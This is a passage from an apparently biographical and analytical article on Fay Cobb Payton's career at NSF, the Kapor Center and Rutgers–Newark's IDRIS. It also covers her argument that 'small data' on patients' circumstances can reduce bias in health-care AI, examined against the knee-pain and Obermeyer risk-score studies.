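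As a compromise, NSF could keep the programme's limit on earlier funding and drop the test of student enrolment, so that any college with little CISE money could apply. That would address the concentration of funding without using race, and heavy teaching loads are a problem at many small colleges. It would also spread the money over more colleges, some with few minority students. The change would suit a programme meant to build research capacity in more places, but it would be a weaker way to bring Black, Hispanic and Native American students into computing research.

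### The National Academies and the Kapor Center

At NSF, Payton also arranged funding for a study of women of color in technology by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. It was a consensus study, in which a committee of outside experts reviews the evidence and agrees on recommendations. Brookings credits Payton with providing the initial NSF funds, and blackcomputeHER says she led the agency's funding and support. She later joined the team that publicised the report, *Transforming Trajectories*, and advised the group that the Academies set up to act on it.

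The subject was close to that of her book on intersectionality. She has also served on the Academies' committee on women in science, engineering and medicine and on another about racism and diversity in scientific organisations.

After her rotation she became chief programs officer at the Kapor Center, where she led its strategy for building what it calls the tech ecosystem, meaning the schools, employers, investors and community groups that affect who enters the industry. *Lili Gangas*, the center's staff biography of a colleague, describes it as an operating foundation concerned with technology and racial justice. An operating foundation runs its own programmes instead of mainly giving grants. The center works on everything from school computing to venture capital, so Payton's remit was much wider than at the NSF, where her programme dealt with university research.

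### Rutgers–Newark and IDRIS

Payton came to Rutgers–Newark as a visiting scholar and special advisor to the chancellor. She is now a tenured professor of mathematics and computer science there, with an affiliate post at Rutgers New Jersey Medical School. Her Brookings biography lists her as special advisor "for Inclusive Innovation", but the current biographies from Rutgers University – Newark and Rutgers SPAA (*Fay Cobb Payton, PhD*) omit the word "Inclusive". None of the three biographies is dated or explains the change. Tonya Smith-Jackson became the university's chancellor on 1 August 2025, but there is no evidence that her arrival or the federal campaign against diversity programmes led to the new title.

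Payton has also been a research and evaluation lead for a regional hub of NSF's Innovation Corps, according to IDRIS's *Research & Innovation*. The Innovation Corps teaches scientists to test whether there is a market for their inventions. NSF gave the Princeton-led hub $15 million over five years, shared among several universities.

Her main post is executive director of the Institute for Data, Research and Innovation Science (IDRIS), which Rutgers–Newark launched in 2025. The institute studies how data and AI affect health care, education, public safety and other parts of city life. It also trains students and works with community groups, companies and government. According to IDRIS, a Roadmaps Grant from the university's academic affairs office funds the institute.

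IDRIS's partners include the medical school and the Newark Public Safety Collaborative, another Rutgers–Newark group. At the launch, Rutgers said the institute might, for example, help residents track air pollution and share the results with officials. This would widen participation in research as well as its benefits, because residents would help produce the evidence. But this was an ambition, and most public descriptions of IDRIS still cover its aims more than finished projects.

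Payton also served on New Jersey's AI task force. The state published its report in November 2024, and officials said at the launch that IDRIS was taking up many of the task force's recommendations. By October 2025 the institute had joined a state organisation that works on health care quality, according to NJHCQI's *Take Five Interview with Fay Cobb Payton, PhD, MBA* (2025). Payton told the launch audience that it mattered who collects data, how they collect it and who curates it, questions she has pressed hardest in medicine.

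## Small data and bias in health care AI

In 2011 Payton began a project on how Black women at college look for information about HIV, and how websites and social media could serve them better. The NSF gave the project $284,360 over three years, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that African Americans made up about 14% of the US population but an estimated 44% of new HIV infections in 2009, and that the rate of new infections among Black women was 15 times that among white women. Most earlier prevention research on Black women had dealt with poor city neighbourhoods and left out students.

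### The MyHealthImpact study

The project built a website, myHealthImpactNetwork, with accounts on Twitter, Tumblr and YouTube. Payton told the local broadcaster WRAL, in *NC State professor uses students, Twitter to impact HIV prevention change*, that she wanted young people to shape the message and pass it on to each other. Three students worked on the design. Students in an earlier study had asked for plain language, pictures of people who looked like them, statistics presented as graphics and a social media presence, and the team provided all four.

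In *Online HIV Awareness and Technology Affordance Benefits for Black Female Collegians*, Payton and Kvasny examined whether students got what the designers had intended. Between October 2011 and April 2013, they held focus groups with women aged 18 to 24 at two universities, one in North Carolina and one in Pennsylvania. The abstract gives 11 groups and 60 students, but the methods section gives six groups and 40 students. Early groups discussed existing HIV websites, and later ones reviewed the new site.

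The students liked the site but were reluctant to be seen using it. None of the Pennsylvania participants followed the project on Twitter, though most had active accounts. One said people would automatically think she was HIV-positive. Another worried that parents could trace what a student had read on a computer. Many preferred a pamphlet or a conversation with a health professional. "We thought it would resonate and be accepted, and we were wrong," Payton said in NC State's *Study Finds Online HIV Prevention Resources Face Resistance*. The team then added mental health, fitness and health insurance to the site, and opened it to Black men, so that following it would no longer suggest an interest in HIV.

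The focus groups were too small to show how common the fear was. Nearly every woman in the Pennsylvania groups said she was not sexually active, so some may have seen little use for HIV advice anyway. The researchers did not measure whether the site led anyone to take an HIV test.

A count of Twitter followers would have suggested that the students did not care about HIV prevention, and the team learned otherwise only by talking to them. Twelve years after the project began, Payton raised the same problem in her argument about AI, criticizing software that records whether patients follow their treatment but not why.

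### The diabetes example

Payton was writing about AI in medicine by spring 2020, when her business school, Poole College of Management, published *AI and Health Disparities in the Age of COVID-19*. She made her fullest case for small data in a 2023 Scientific American opinion essay, *Without Small Data, AI in Health Care Contributes to Disparities*.

The essay begins with a talk she heard at an international conference. The speaker described an AI tool that looked for patterns among people with diabetes to help doctors plan their treatment better. He said the typical participant was a 55-year-old Black woman who read at the level of a 12- to 14-year-old, had a body mass index that suggested obesity, and rarely kept to her treatment plan. The model used data such as medications, laboratory tests and diagnosis codes, and recorded adherence to treatment only as yes or no.

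Payton objected that this left out the reasons. Some participants had to travel for more than an hour by bus or train to reach a medical centre. Others had jobs that made it hard to see a doctor during business hours. Some people with diabetes live where fresh food is hard to buy, and 16% of people with diabetes have trouble getting enough food, compared with 9% of people without the disease.

A yes-or-no record hides differences that matter for treatment. Suppose two women each miss half their appointments, one because of the bus journey and the other because she works when the clinic is open. The model stores "no" for both, but a video appointment at noon would help only the first woman. The second needs an evening clinic. Payton herself suggests longer-acting medicines, which patients take less often, and care that does not require travel. Without such changes, she argues, doctors will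 prescribe plans that patients cannot follow and conclude that the patients do not care about their health.

She does not name the speaker or the study, so readers cannot check how the tool performed. She also does not compare it with a version that had the missing information. The example makes a good case that the doctors needed to know more, but it does not show whether the missing information would have improved the model.

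### What counts as small data

Payton defines small data as information about people's experience, choices and knowledge and, more broadly, about the social determinants of health. These are the conditions people live and work in, such as income, housing, schooling and access to care. She contrasts small data with "big data", her term for medical records, images and biomarkers (measurable signs of disease, such as blood sugar).

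Small data and social determinants overlap but are not the same. The lack of a supermarket in a neighbourhood is a social determinant, and a researcher can find it on a map. A patient's reason for skipping an evening dose is small data too, but usually someone has to ask her for it. The word "small" can mislead, because a file of bus times for every address in the country would be enormous and would still count as small data. In machine learning, the term more often means having few examples to learn from.

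Small data about how a patient lives would not correct every bias Payton describes. One example she cites is the pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen. It can read too high on darker skin and so make a case of COVID-19 look milder than it is. She blames how quickly developers worked on the algorithms, but hospitals had used these devices for decades before the pandemic, and the error arises when light passes through skin. Better sensors and testing on people with darker skin would address it.

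### The "4.7 times" figure

Payton also writes that algorithmic predictions "account for 4.7 times more health disparities in pain", in a sentence that goes on to list racial biases in three medical specialties. The figure matches a result from research on knee osteoarthritis, where it is evidence in favour of AI, but readers will probably take Payton's sentence to mean that algorithms made the disparities worse.

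Black patients report more knee pain than other patients even when radiologists grade the damage on their X-rays as equal. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to the pain, or the standard grade misses damage inside it. To find out which, the researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict how much pain each patient had reported, then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from other patients.

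On the study's pain scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the standard measure of severity, and 6.1 points among patients with the same score from the algorithm. The grade therefore explained 9% of the gap and the algorithm 43%, or 4.7 times as much. Payton's phrase "relative to the standard deviation" seems to be a slip, because the comparison was with the radiologist's grade.

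Using the algorithm's score instead of the grade would have doubled the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery, from 11% to 22%. This is a projection, since no one used the score to treat patients. The algorithm explained only 16% of the variation in pain between individuals, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it used.

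Part of this result supports Payton's case. When the researchers retrained the network without Black patients, it explained only 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for mixed training sets of the same size. The network also learned from patients' own reports of pain, which are small data by her definition. But the result is also a reason not to explain every disparity by how people live, because much of the pain that doctors might have attributed to hard lives seemed to have a physical cause in the joint.

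### When cost stands in for need

In a keynote at the Minority Health Conference at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in early 2025, Payton described an algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with long-term illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 paper by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, showed that the algorithm favoured white patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

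The bias arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care instead of how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so their bills understated their needs. If two people have equally severe diabetes and heart disease, but one sees specialists regularly and has bills of $12,000 a year while the other cannot get to appointments and has bills of $7,000, an algorithm that forecasts both bills perfectly will give the second person a lower score. The extra help will then go to the first.

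Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the figure for Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is probably the percentage of programme places that would go to Black patients, although Rose Hoban, who covered the conference for NC Health News, described it as the percentage of Black patients whom the algorithm would assign to the programme. The health system in the study automatically selected people above the 97th percentile of risk, or about 1,500 of the 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients in the sample. But 46.5% of the Black patients would be more than 2,800 people, nearly twice the number of places.

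The researchers got the figure for the increase from a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients in the selected group with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, according to NIHCM, a health policy foundation. Hoban also wrote, incorrectly, that removing cost from the algorithm or adding race to it would have produced the increase. To repair the algorithm itself, the researchers worked with its manufacturer to change what it predicted. A target that combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions cut the bias by more than 80% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

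### Does small data make models fairer?

In both repairs, the researchers chose a better target for the algorithm, replacing a radiologist's grade with reported pain and cost with illness. They didn't add data about patients' transport, jobs or food. Small data of this kind might even have made the cost algorithm worse. If people with long bus journeys see doctors less often, their care costs less, and a model with data on those journeys could lower their scores further.

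The effect also depends on what a clinic does with a prediction. A model that includes travel times could forecast missed appointments more accurately. One clinic might use the forecast to arrange transport for a patient with a long journey. Another might use an equally accurate forecast to book a second patient into the same slot, without making the first patient's journey any easier.

There is still good reason to expect small data to help in some cases. *Governance for anti-racist AI in healthcare* (2025), an opinion article about psychiatry, attributes much of the poorer performance of clinical algorithms for Black patients to stress from racism, which varies from person to person and which a single "race" variable cannot capture. To illustrate the idea with travel, suppose half the Black patients in a study live near a clinic and do 10 points better than their group's average, while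 the other half live far away and do 10 points worse. A model given only their race will predict the average and be wrong by 10 points for each of them. Adding travel time removes the error. If nearly all the white patients live close by, the model was already accurate for them, so the new information narrows the gap in accuracy between the groups.

That shows how small data could work, but not how often it does. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of attempts to reduce bias, and 85% reported success. Most attempts rebalanced the training data, changed how the model handled race or sex, or adjusted its output for each group. The review's list of techniques has no category for adding information about patients' circumstances. All 35 studies used past records, and none tested a technique in a working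 clinic. The search stopped at November 2022, so the review also leaves out the chatbots and other generative tools that hospitals have adopted since. The results are encouraging about reducing bias in general, but they provide little support for Payton's remedy.

### Missing answers and privacy

Gathering small data is harder than gathering laboratory results. Clinics usually ask about transport and work during appointments, but the people with the worst transport and the least flexible jobs miss the most appointments. If software treats a blank answer as "no problem", it will record the patients with the most difficulties as having none. Developers can record "not asked" separately, and staff can phone people who miss appointments. Maps and bus timetables can fill some gaps, though they will be wrong about a patient who gets lifts from a relative.

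In a related criticism of big data, Payton told Rutgers-Newark that most US patient data comes from California, Massachusetts and New York, presumably meaning the data developers use to train algorithms. A model trained on patients in those states may not account for someone in rural Mississippi who has no access to a bus or train.

Privacy is the harder objection, and Payton's HIV research is some of the best evidence for it. The students avoided being publicly linked even to HIV education because of what others might infer. Patients may be just as wary of disclosing hunger, debt or a second job to a hospital's software, especially if they don't know who else will see the answers. In the essay, Payton wants doctors to understand how a patient lives, works, travels and worships, but many people would want at least their religious practice kept out of a database.

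One answer is to collect only information that could change the treatment. A long journey can justify a different prescription, but a patient's religion seldom will. Payton also says that small data can enter at any stage, including when people interpret a model's results. A doctor can therefore ask about a patient's bus journey and prescribe a longer-acting medicine without anyone adding the answer to a training set. This would protect privacy better and help patients now, but it would not correct the model's scores for patients whom no one asks.

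### The Milbank article and human review

In *Targeting Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Health Care*, published in the health policy journal *The Milbank Quarterly*, Hurd, Payton and Hood (2024) called on policymakers to adopt a national AI health strategy that would serve the "Quintuple Aim": better population health, better experiences for patients, lower costs, the well-being of health workers, and equity. They want transparency, the involvement of patients and communities in every stage of development and use, and "algorithmic vigilance", which means watching for harm after a system is in use, as regulators do with drugs. They doubt that technology alone can fix American health care, because it will inherit the system's gaps and exclusions. They also recommend closer review of the data used in algorithms and more diversity among developers and doctors, a remedy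 Payton had already proposed for hiring software.

Another of their aims is to minimise race-based medicine. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, define this as medicine that relies on algorithms in which race stands in for biological differences. They recommend considering race together with racism and social conditions. Researchers have not settled how to do this. Of the studies that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed, five tried to reduce bias by including traits such as race in the model and four by leaving them out. Small data is clearly useful here, because a model with data on a patient's income, housing and access to care has less need to use race as a proxy for them.

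The article makes broad policy proposals and assigns the work jointly to developers, users, the public, providers, health systems and policymakers, so it is hard to say who is at fault if nothing is done. The Obermeyer study suggests a narrower rule that a regulator could enforce. Before a hospital uses a risk score, the vendor would have to show that patients with the same score are equally ill, whatever their race.

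Payton most often recommends keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews or can change what the system recommends. "You always need a human in the loop, particularly in health care," she said at the 2025 conference. She said that developers largely work without public health and clinical experts in the room, and that the technology was "running wild" while health policy tried to catch up. She was talking about biased tools in use today, and she did not discuss the loss of human control over advanced AI there or in her Scientific American essay. She also sees benefits in medical AI. She told the same audience, citing Harvard research, that earlier diagnosis could halve some treatment costs, and she has told Rutgers-Newark that AI could help doctors read images and monitor patients.

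Many writers share her view of human review. *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity* (2026), a review of published advice, includes the principles that human deliberation must accompany AI and that AI should not be the only decision maker. But these principles are not evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. In the hiring experiment described earlier, people often followed a biased system's advice. Doctors may do better with patients they know, but they can also overlook the same things as the software. At the conference in Payton's essay, a human speaker presented the typical patient as someone who rarely followed her treatment, without explaining why. In the knee research, the algorithm detected signs of pain that the radiologists' grade had missed.

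Small data could make human review more useful. A doctor who sees only a risk score has little basis for changing it, but hearing that the patient works nights gives the doctor information missing from the model. The doctor also needs time to ask about such details and the authority to overrule the system. Hospitals could check whether this works by recording how often doctors change a recommendation, for which patients, and how those patients fare afterwards.
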